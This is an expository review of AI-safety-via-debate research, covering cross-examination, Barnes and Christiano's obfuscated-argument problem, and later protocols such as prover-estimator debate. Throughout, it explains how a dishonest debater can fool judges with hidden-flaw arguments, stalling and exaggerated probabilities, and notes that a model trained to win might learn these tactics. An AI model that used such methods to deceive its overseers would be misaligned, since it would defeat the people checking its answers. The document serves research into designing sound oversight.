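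Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a computation that runs for 2^n steps and whose state (the information it holds at any one moment) is longer than the whole transcript. A dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation ends in state C and gives a vague description of a state B halfway through. The vagueness does no harm at first, because only one halfway state follows from the known starting point, and reaching C would require a different one. The two states differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit and attacks whichever half of the computation the answer contradicts.

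After another round, the debate covers a stretch between two vaguely described states, with a third in the middle. Exponentially many readings of the middle state may now fit the state before it, and exponentially many may fit the state after it, even if none fits both. The honest debater cannot find out which half contains the error by asking any reasonable number of questions.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, for any single bit of the state at any step. If the copy's answers are consistent, they form a complete record of the computation without anyone having to write it down. Because the proof assumes that each debater knows how the other would answer, the honest debater can use this record to find a faulty step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits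 to make the step look valid, the honest debater asks the copy the same question and shows the judge the contradiction.

This is why cross-examination takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. The saved copy serves as this proof. The honest debater can look up any line of it, and the dishonest debater cannot change a line after learning which one will be challenged.

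The proof requires debaters with unlimited computing power, and people disagreed about how useful such results are. In July 2020 Evan Hubinger sorted safety schemes by complexity class in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. By his definition, a scheme reaches a class if the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model's answers correct, even if the human could never check those answers. One commenter objected that no physical machine could play optimally on problems this hard, so the proofs do not show that any buildable system would be safe. Another replied that the classes had always been an analogy and that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful. Irving and colleagues had said in 2018 that they did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

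The theorem gives a principled reason to think that the rule blocks a family of dishonest strategies, including ones that nobody on the team had tried. Barnes told Filan that she wanted arguments of this kind because knowing that some people had tried and failed to break the rules was not enough. The theorem does not predict how often judges will be right in debates between people.

### Looping and probabilities

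The rules also had to specify who chooses the next point of dispute. If a randomly chosen side picks each time, a dishonest debater can ask the same question on every turn they get, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. Stalling like this helps a debater who is losing, and the scheme is of little use if dishonest debaters can force a draw.

Barnes and Christiano required a debater to give up a small part of their score to make the choice. After each round, both sides say whether they will give up the points. If only one will, that side chooses. If both will, one is picked at random, and if neither will, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, because winning at the end more than makes up for them. A dishonest debater with no real mistake to find loses a little more each time. The method depends on the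 honest debater knowing where the mistake is. The obfuscated argument, the one failure the team could not fix, occurs when they do not.

Uncertain claims needed different scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater will look more accurate. If the side that looks more accurate simply wins, the dishonest debater will win 98 times in 100, and debaters trained to win will learn to exaggerate.

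Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters expect the best score when they state their real probability. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. With natural logarithms, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 on the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator gains about 2 in total and loses about 10.6. The debaters have to train for the highest expected score, because the exaggerator still scores higher in most individual debates.

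Another rule change dealt with claims that depend on one another. An honest debater may know that A and B cannot both be true without knowing which is false. If they give each a probability of 50 per cent, a judge who treats the two as independent will think there is a 25 per cent chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, debaters take their opponent's earlier answers as given when they answer. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true.

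### People in the role of saved copies

Since nobody can save a copy of a person, the team needed substitutes for cross-examination. One was backtracking, in which the debaters tell each other as much as they can about how they would answer questions. If an answer still surprises the opponent, they return to the round where the disputed statement appeared, the debater being questioned commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side could predict the other's answers, which has the same effect as committing to them at the outset.

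Backtracking requires good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep claiming to be surprised. Good faith is an odd requirement for a debater whose job is to deceive, but Barnes and colleagues thought it acceptable because they were testing rules meant for machines, which would not need this substitute. Their debates therefore did not test cross-examination against a liar who was free to abuse the procedure.

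In the other substitute, each debater has a partner who waits outside. When a debater suspects that an opponent has changed an answer to suit the moment, the opponent's partner reads the debate and the team's notes, but only up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one the opponent's partner gave. A correct guess wins the debate. If the opponent's answer was straightforward, the two answers should look alike and the guess should be no better than chance.

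The team had not tried this when they published it in 2020, and a reader soon pointed out a flaw. A debater who expects to lose would prefer a coin toss, so the dishonest side should challenge as soon as its chances of winning fall below one half. In the version that Barnes and Christiano described that December, the partner answers the cross-examination questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

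Workers recruited as judges through Positly, another online service, still gave poor verdicts, partly because they were not paying attention or did not reason well. Barnes and Christiano wrote a short screening test and accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This kept out careless judges and those who might solve the problem without the debate. A separate person, the question-definer, decided what the wording of a problem meant. The question-definer could not see the debate or the answer, and was supposed to know no more physics than a judge.

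In August 2020, Barnes asked in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for outsiders to attack the team's rules. The team wanted people who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception", and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered to pay 30 dollars an hour, and screened judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. If the rules held up, the team expected to bring in more attackers or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

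### No overall score, and few successors

The team did not publish the share of debates that honesty won under any version of the rules, either in the 2020 write-up or in the December update, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to 90 per cent. The failures are much better documented than the fixes. A reader can inspect the iceberg argument and see why it is hard to answer in 250 characters. The evidence that cross-examination helps consists of worked examples, a proof about ideal debaters, and the statement by Barnes and colleagues that it "seems to help in practice".

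Most later human studies left out cross-examination, so they could not measure its effect. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly competitive student debaters and again used stories that the judge could not read. Judges could question the debaters in every round, but whoever answered had seen the whole debate so far and knew which answer would help. The debaters could also show the judge verified quotations, which establish what the story says but not what a debater meant by an ambiguous claim.

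Michael and colleagues also chose not to tell judges to punish every exposed lie as heavily as possible, because their honest debaters sometimes made mistakes. In at least one case, an honest debater lied because it seemed a good tactic. Cross-examination between people would have the same problem, since an honest person can contradict themselves by accident.

The practical obstacle disappears when the debaters are language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023, one can question an earlier copy by running the same model with the later messages removed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) still relied on hidden texts and verified quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 507 people on scientific and technological topics,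 with copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, with no questioning of earlier copies.

Carro and colleagues did worry about ambiguity, though for a different reason. They expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they instructed each debater to keep to one coherent position on the general topic. This may be enough for models that follow instructions. A model trained to win would have a reason to look for loopholes in the instruction, and its opponent would have no saved copy of it to question.

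Theorists have since used the term "cross-examination" for a different procedure. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 work, one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single faulty step. Every step has a precise meaning, so the iceberg problem could not arise. UK AISI's research agenda for complexity theory lists the original version among alternative debate protocols.

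## The obfuscated-argument problem

All the repairs that Barnes and colleagues made to debate rely on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-argument problem and said they had no fix for it.

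An argument is obfuscated, in their sense, when four things are true of it:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search through it is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

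Cross-examination does not help here. It catches debaters who change their answers, but this dishonest debater can answer every question consistently. A copy of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate would know no more than the honest debater about which step is false.

Barnes encountered a small example of this problem in 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid moves faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but could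 not identify the mistake.

The perpetual-motion argument is simpler, and a judge might well prefer it. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to settle a debate by deciding one very small claim rather than by preferring the simpler argument, because they doubted that people could weigh two large arguments in a field they did not understand.

### Why the judge cannot tell

Suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion with a long argument in which every step matters. The dishonest debater replies that there is probably a mistake somewhere but cannot say where. The judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it, and another who says the chance is too high. The judge sees the same thing when the dishonest debater makes an obfuscated argument and the honest debater cannot locate the flaw.

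Checking individual steps barely helps the judge, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks 50 at random, they will find no error 95 per cent of the time. They would also find no error in an honest argument, so they learn very little from checking.

The judge therefore needs a rule for long arguments in which nobody has found a flaw. Accepting them gives up soundness, because obfuscated arguments will win, while rejecting them gives up completeness, because honest answers that need a long argument will lose. Barnes said in 2025 that she had always thought of the problem as one of completeness, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Under that rule, however, debate cannot be used on many of the questions it was meant for.

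The honest debater can also try to persuade the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail: the claim may be false, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or they may know it for a reason they cannot convey in a debate, such as an intuition from seeing many examples.

Barnes and Christiano also looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument does not follow the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but many honest arguments don't either. An expert who reached an answer through a shortcut or a hunch has to justify it to the judge or write out a longer argument that doesn't rely on it. Obfuscated arguments are also long, and a single error can invalidate them, but both can be true of honest arguments.

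One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater's reasons might be only experience with many physics problems and a feeling that the opponent's approach makes things messy. She told Filan that she might find an argument in mechanics suspicious because arguments about energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which strategies were reasonable. A lay judge is in that position with most subjects.

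### A number that neither debater can factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Both debaters can know that it does, because quick tests show whether a number is prime without finding its factors.

The honest debater reports the result of such a test and argues that the test is reliable, claiming that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. They choose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, these two claims are equally likely to be true.

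At least one of the dishonest claims is false. An honest debater who could reliably say which one could factor the number by asking the same question about narrower and narrower ranges. Since they cannot factor the number, they have to guess. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, the chance that the remaining range contains a particular factor after 20 guesses is about one in a million. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof has a mistake and that they do not know where it is either.

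Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about primality testing is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake, that is evidence that the proof has none, whereas nobody would expect to find the factors even though they exist. Judges could also learn to refuse arguments like the dishonest one. Barnes also pointed out to Filan that the honest proof is fairly short, so a judge could have every step checked.

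The worry is about questions where the two sides look more alike. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. Theorists, including Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), still use factoring as their standard example because nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers.

### Building the argument in logic

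Barnes and Christiano also give a construction that works for any false statement, provided that the debaters have enough other statements whose truth they cannot determine. Call the false statement F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50 per cent chance of being true. They then claim:

1. A.
2. A implies F.

The claims "not A implies F" and "A implies F" together prove F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if F is false, exactly one of the claims is false, the first when A is false and the second when A is true. The honest debater can tell which one only by finding out whether A is true.

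Suppose the honest debater guesses and attacks the first claim. The dishonest debater now has to defend A, so they choose another statement B with even odds and claim:

1. B implies A.
2. "B implies A" implies A.

If A is true, both of these are true, and the honest debater has attacked the wrong claim and will never find a flaw. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. If the honest debater had attacked "A implies F" instead, the dishonest debater would have split that claim in the same way, using a new statement C.

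The second round could have used the simpler pair "B" and "B implies A", but that would give the honest debater more false claims to find. If A is true and B is false, the dishonest debater has supported a true claim with a false one. A debater who used the simpler pair in every round would end up with about a third of their claims false, and a few random checks would expose them. With the longer form, a true claim always splits into two true claims, so the complete argument never has more than one false claim at the bottom.

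After d rounds of splitting, the complete argument has 2^d claims, one of which is false. At depth 10 there are 1,024, and a debater who chooses at random finds the false one about once in 1,024 tries. Even after 1,000 separate debates, with the honest side guessing afresh each time, there would be a 38 per cent chance that it had never found the flaw. The dishonest debater has a much easier job because each debate follows a single path. They write two claims a round, or 20 in all, and never have to produce the other thousand or so.

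The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. For an answer A, "B implies A" is one such subclaim. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if everyone accepts it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then does the same for the next claim under attack. After many rounds, they may be defending something true. If not, they have collected many false claims that they are allowed to assume, which make a false answer easy to defend.

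### The physics trees

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples for three: the iceberg, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string.

Each example is a tree of subquestions, with an honest and a dishonest answer to each. The dishonest answers to a question's subquestions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question itself. A dishonest answer may not follow from the ones below it, or the dishonest answer to one of the lowest questions may be clearly worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to check every question in the tree, and at the early branches they could not tell which half contained it.

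For comparison, they published parts of two honest trees. One, for a question they called "Switch", had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was written. The largest disagreement about any of its lowest claims was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent, so the dishonest debater granted that every one of these claims was very likely true.

Small doubts of this kind add up. If 30 independent claims each have a 96 per cent chance of being true, there is only a 29 per cent chance that all of them are. The dishonest debater can accept each claim as very likely and still say, without contradiction, that the conclusion is probably false.

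The judge must then make a very fine distinction. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9 per cent probability, the dishonest debater gives it 96 per cent, and the logarithmic rule sets their scores. The judge should favour the honest debater only if about 99 per cent sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano say that the judge often needs at least that much confidence at the bottom of the tree, and that this is probably unreasonable to expect.

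The other honest tree, for a question called "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest side would probably have lost if the debate had been decided on one particular node. To repair that node, the honest debaters would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air as well as in water.

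Debaters also used obfuscated arguments in free-text debates. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that these arguments mattered there, because a dishonest debater already had easier tactics, such as evasion.

### What the experiments added

Theorists already knew that perfect play might be impossible for any real debater. In a 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues described a related difficulty with random processes. If each step of a simulation includes some noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The honest debater then has no single bad step to attack.

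Barnes and colleagues had also worked out abstract versions before the December update. One changes the 2018 prime-counting game, which the honest debater wins by always knowing which half of the range has the false count. In the new version, the debaters know the correct total but can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate in longer ones. The dishonest debater overstates the total by, say, 8 and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 4 too high. The honest debater's estimate is too rough to show which half to attack, so they pick one and the excess halves again. After ten rounds, the excess averages less than a hundredth of a unit, so the count for the range they have reached is almost certainly correct.

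The only new observation Barnes and Christiano claim in the December update is that people could often create such situations in ordinary language, in a way that seemed hard to distinguish from honest play. If so, the difficulty is not limited to a few special problems such as factoring, and a model trained to win debates might learn a general way to create it.

### A smaller hope for debate

Researchers knew that real debaters would not have unlimited computing power, but they hoped a model would represent a problem in clever, compact ways. When the opponent challenged part of its answer, the model would unpack that part into steps a person could check, even if the complete argument in human terms was exponentially long. This is how the proofs for PSPACE and NEXP were supposed to apply to real systems. Barnes and Christiano now called the hope "overly optimistic".

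*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an argument with a million steps that a model can judge, each of which must be expanded into a million smaller steps for a person to check. If the opponent can point to the bad step, the debaters write out the first million steps and the million that explain the disputed one, but if the opponent knows only that some step is bad, the debaters have to write out all trillion smaller steps.

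When debaters cannot find flaws, a judge can trust a long argument only after checking enough of it to be confident that it has none. But Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who can run that many checks does not need an elaborate debate, because both debaters can write out their entire proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them. They therefore concluded that a judge can trust debate between polynomial-time debaters only for problems in MA, the class that one written proof can settle. A reader proposed a similar scheme in which debaters write full arguments in advance and quote from each other's. Barnes answered that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down, though it was close to how she imagined running debate in practice.

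An argument can also be trustworthy if it is robust, meaning that it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least 100 of its 1,000 supporting steps are false. A judge who checks 22 steps at random then has a 90 per cent chance of finding a false one whenever the conclusion fails. If a single false step is enough to ruin the conclusion, the judge must check 900 steps to have the same chance. Prover-estimator debate relies on this kind of robustness. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that were either small enough or robust enough.

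They based this belief partly on how human experts work. An expert often has good reason to be 90 per cent confident in an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can verify at every step. The expert uses concepts that make the argument short, and trusts them because of long experience, which is difficult to turn into a chain of simpler claims. An obfuscated argument can avoid those concepts altogether, in which case knowing the right answer does not help the expert find the flaw.

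### Amplification and learning the prior

Iterated amplification has no dishonest debater, but Barnes thought it had an equivalent problem. The person who divides up a question may ask the model subquestions that it does not know how to answer. Suppose they want to know whether a large number is prime, and ask whether it has a factor in one range at a time. A model that cannot factor the number does best to answer "no" for each range, since that is nearly always right. The person combines these answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

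Dividing the question well, for instance by asking about a primality test, would have led to the right answer. Barnes argued that nobody can always tell a good division from a bad one without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions, which amplification is meant to avoid. She made this argument briefly in reply to a reader and said a post on it would follow. Another reader later looked for the post and could not find it, so the case against amplification has had much less scrutiny than the case against debate.

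Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. Debate is poorly suited to the second kind. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge either figure. But no efficient model would store how well the rule had worked on each piece of data, so neither debater could argue this way properly.

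The two researchers therefore moved away from debate and towards an idea of Christiano's called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation. A prior is the set of beliefs a learner has before seeing any data. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thinks that neural networks start with the wrong prior, one that does not capture what people believe, and that this affects how they generalise. The aim is to get the answers a person would give after learning from all the data the model has seen. People would supervise how the model applies its knowledge to new questions, so they would not have to verify each conclusion through an argument. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" because of the number of serious open questions.

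### Doubts about the original evidence

Later researchers have generally taken the problem as established. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe it as a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a solution to it among the four things needed to use debate to train an advanced system towards the right objective. Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further and infer from the human experiments that debates in some settings will probably tend to end in obfuscation.

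The theoretical part of the problem does not depend on the experiments. If factoring is as hard as it seems, the factoring example shows that a debate that follows one path at a time cannot be sound in general when the debaters have limited computing power. The experiments are relevant to how often the problem arises with ordinary questions, but there is little evidence about that.

Four months after the update, Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had come up with several obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that someone could become good at producing them with practice. She did not think this should necessarily convince other people, though she remained pessimistic. Barnes and Christiano name four people who took part in many of the debates and thank four contractors. They publish examples only from similar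 physics problems and give no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won before a judge.

The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the problem. The team had looked for puzzles that mislead attentive people and that no simple, decisive argument can settle. This excluded many of the questions on which an honest debater could have given a short, convincing argument, which is their best chance against an obfuscated one.

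It is also unclear how well hidden the flaws were. A reader noticed that in the ball-on-a-string example, the honest debater spread their doubt evenly over all the claims, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the mistake. Barnes replied, "Not systematically", and said she would be excited for people to run such experiments. If other physicists found the flaws within an hour, the examples would show the limits of a few debaters more than a limit of debate. The result would be easier to interpret if experts with plenty of time also failed. But Barnes also pointed out that people may not be naturally good at constructing these arguments and that models might be better, so weak human examples would not rule the problem out.

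In 2025 Barnes raised two further doubts about her own work. Her recipe for building an obfuscated argument for any claim might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, because they could have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The debate about the pipes gives some support to this second doubt. The perpetual-motion argument did not depend on finding the error in the use of Bernoulli's principle, and the honest side might have won with it under rules that let a judge compare whole arguments. Barnes still thought it was easy to name cases with no compact, stable argument, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation, but she allowed that such cases might be relatively rare.

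## Can debate be redesigned so that hidden flaws no longer win?

Under the rules that Barnes and Christiano studied, an honest debater had to find the false part of an opponent's argument, even when nobody could. Theorists have since tried to solve this obfuscated-argument problem by removing that requirement. They have tried making the dishonest debater write out the whole argument, and letting the honest debater state how doubtful each part is without pointing to the false one.

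### Writing everything out

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work done by both the judge and the honest debater. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation that answers the question. Wherever the computation calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. The other debater, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. To train a model that drafts legal contracts, for example, a developer would show a rater a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

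People do not always give the same answer, so in another version Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob challenges that number, the judge asks for several human answers to check whether it is about right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote the main theorem for this version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

A flaw cannot stay hidden in such a debate, because Bob can read every step and each is simple enough to check. But an argument written out in steps that a person could judge may be too long even for a model to produce. If Alice instead writes a shorter version and expands only the step Bob asks about, Bob has to know which step to pick, so an obfuscated argument can hide the flaw again.

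*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob challenge Alice with related problems that he built and can already answer. For factoring, he could multiply two large primes and ask her which range contains a factor of the product. If she cannot tell, the judge has a reason to distrust her claims about ranges in the original problem. This works only for some kinds of problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

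In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the honest opponent's job. Alice, the prover, still defends an answer by dividing it into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she cannot do reliably if she does not know where the flaw is either.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares Bob to someone reviewing code that puts a whole task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs. The reviewer cannot say where they are, and perhaps the programmer cannot either, but the reviewer can still refuse to trust the code.

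The original proof contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are among the authors of the revised paper of July 2026. Under the revised rules, a debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
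3. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims. A rule agreed in advance determines what they imply, for example that the claim is true if all of them are true, or if most of them are.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false.
5. A trusted random draw picks one combination from Bob's distribution, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
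6. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it carries over, and the debaters go back to step 2.
7. After d divisions, Alice says once more which way Bob is wrong, and human judgement settles the remaining claim.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Suppose Bob's earlier probability for the current claim was p and the verdict is v. Alice's score for the round is

r^k × a × (v − p),

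where a is +1 if she said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. The average value of v is the probability that Bob's new numbers imply for the claim. Alice therefore gains, on average, only when Bob's new numbers disagree with his old one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, v is the human verdict.

The number k counts down from d to 0, and r is a fraction, so the stakes rise every round. A Bob who starts with a false estimate must either move back towards the truth at some point, which makes him inconsistent, or face the human's verdict. Because the stakes rise, Alice then always wins more than she has lost so far. She can also earn a small reward of r^(d+1) at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

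### The theorem and the stability assumption

The fraction r is set at 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive an argument may be to small errors. Let z be the true answers to the subclaims. Replace them with random answers z′, each of which differs from the truth with probability at most ε. The division is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

Pr[verdict(z′) ≠ verdict(z)] ≤ ρε.

If Bob is wrong by at most one percentage point about each subclaim, he can be wrong by at most ρ percentage points about the claim itself.

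The theorem has two halves. For completeness, suppose that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her divisions are ρ-stable. She can then score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is. For soundness, whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average score across questions to at most

Pr[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. An Alice who is right half the time thus earns little more than half of what a truthful Alice can earn.

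If Alice can defend a true answer only with an unstable argument, she loses. This makes debate less useful but should not make it less safe, because soundness does not depend on stability.

The soundness proof has practical limits. It covers Alice's average over many questions, so she may still get away with a lie on some. It also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds him by correcting him repeatedly, using the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this method. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob about as good.

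### A thousand steps with one flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true. She and her opponent, Bob, both know that the conclusion is false and that one step is wrong, but neither knows which. Bob gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. The expected number of false steps is then 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so he can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw.

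Bob can give the conclusion no chance of being true because he states a joint distribution, in which exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. The separate probabilities would not be enough, because if the steps were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance that all of them were true.

The rules also prevent Alice from presenting all 1,000 steps at once. Bob has to cover every combination of subclaims, and the bound on his computing grows with 2^(3q), a number of about 900 digits when q is 1,000. Alice therefore has to divide the argument in stages. Splitting each claim in two would be cheapest for Bob, but splitting it in ten gives rounder numbers:

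| Part of the argument | Bob's probability that it is sound |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps | 0% |
| A block of 100 | 90% |
| A block of 10 | 99% |
| A single step | 99.9% |

Each of these estimates agrees with the one above it, so Alice gains nothing on average from the consistency checks. At the end, a person judges the single step she has chosen. If she said that Bob's estimate was too low, she gains 0.001 in the 99.9 per cent of cases where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the rest, so her average gain is exactly zero.

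Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same numbers. Alice knows that he is wrong at every level, but his numbers agree with one another. She earns nothing until the final round, when the human verdict gives her 0.001. If the designers set ρ at 2, a truthful Alice with a stable argument would earn at least 1/2^4, or 0.0625, over the same three divisions. An honest argument that needs all 1,000 steps to be correct earns about a sixtieth of that and is hard to distinguish from a dishonest one.

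The designers could set ρ at 10, the correct value for a claim that depends on all ten of its parts. The theorem then covers Alice's honest argument, but guarantees her only 0.0001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates, here 1,000, to get a useful signal. Checking steps at random would work about as well.

A stable argument is much harder for Bob to deny. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and Alice claims that most do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. To give her claim no chance, Bob must therefore assign the supporting studies an average probability of being right of 75 per cent or lower. Alice can then pick the study he has underestimated most and show that his probability is at least 25 points too low. This argument has a ρ of 4, however many studies there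 are.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving in the comments that the protocol did not solve the examples in her original report. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading, but the 2026 revision kept it.

In her factoring example, the honest proof about primality testing and the dishonest claims about ranges are both unstable, because each argument fails if any one of its parts is wrong. Alice would therefore now lose with either. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano published have a similar weakness, because they also depend on many necessary claims.

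Pfau asked whether Barnes had already thought of obfuscation as a problem only for completeness. He thought that even if she had, the new result should be significant news to most other people who knew about the problem. Barnes confirmed that she had. Her report had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she had never claimed that soundness could not be achieved.

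Both positions seem right. A judge who keeps debate sound by ignoring every suspicious argument must also give up long arguments that rest on plenty of evidence. Prover-estimator rules allow those arguments to win, and nobody has to recognise obfuscation to defeat it. This improves completeness, but not for the arguments that Barnes had asked about.

Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes arguments in which debaters could quickly locate any flaw from those in which they could not. Mathematicians can quickly locate a flaw in a proposed lemma about primality, but debaters could not do so with the ranges in the factoring argument. Prover-estimator debate does not use this difference. As a partial remedy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This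 would help with the primality proof but probably not with the physics arguments, which depend on ordinary-language claims about what pushes on what.

No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims it rests on. Barnes thought length mattered as well as stability, and she cared most about how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying.

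### Can a better protocol do without stability?

Li and colleagues gave a fairly discouraging answer in October 2026. They designed simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with the more important ones more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

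In their example, Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some assumption. If she says that 66 do and she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding one of them by picking at random. The rules forbid her to rest her claim on only 50 papers, because a single error would then overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50.

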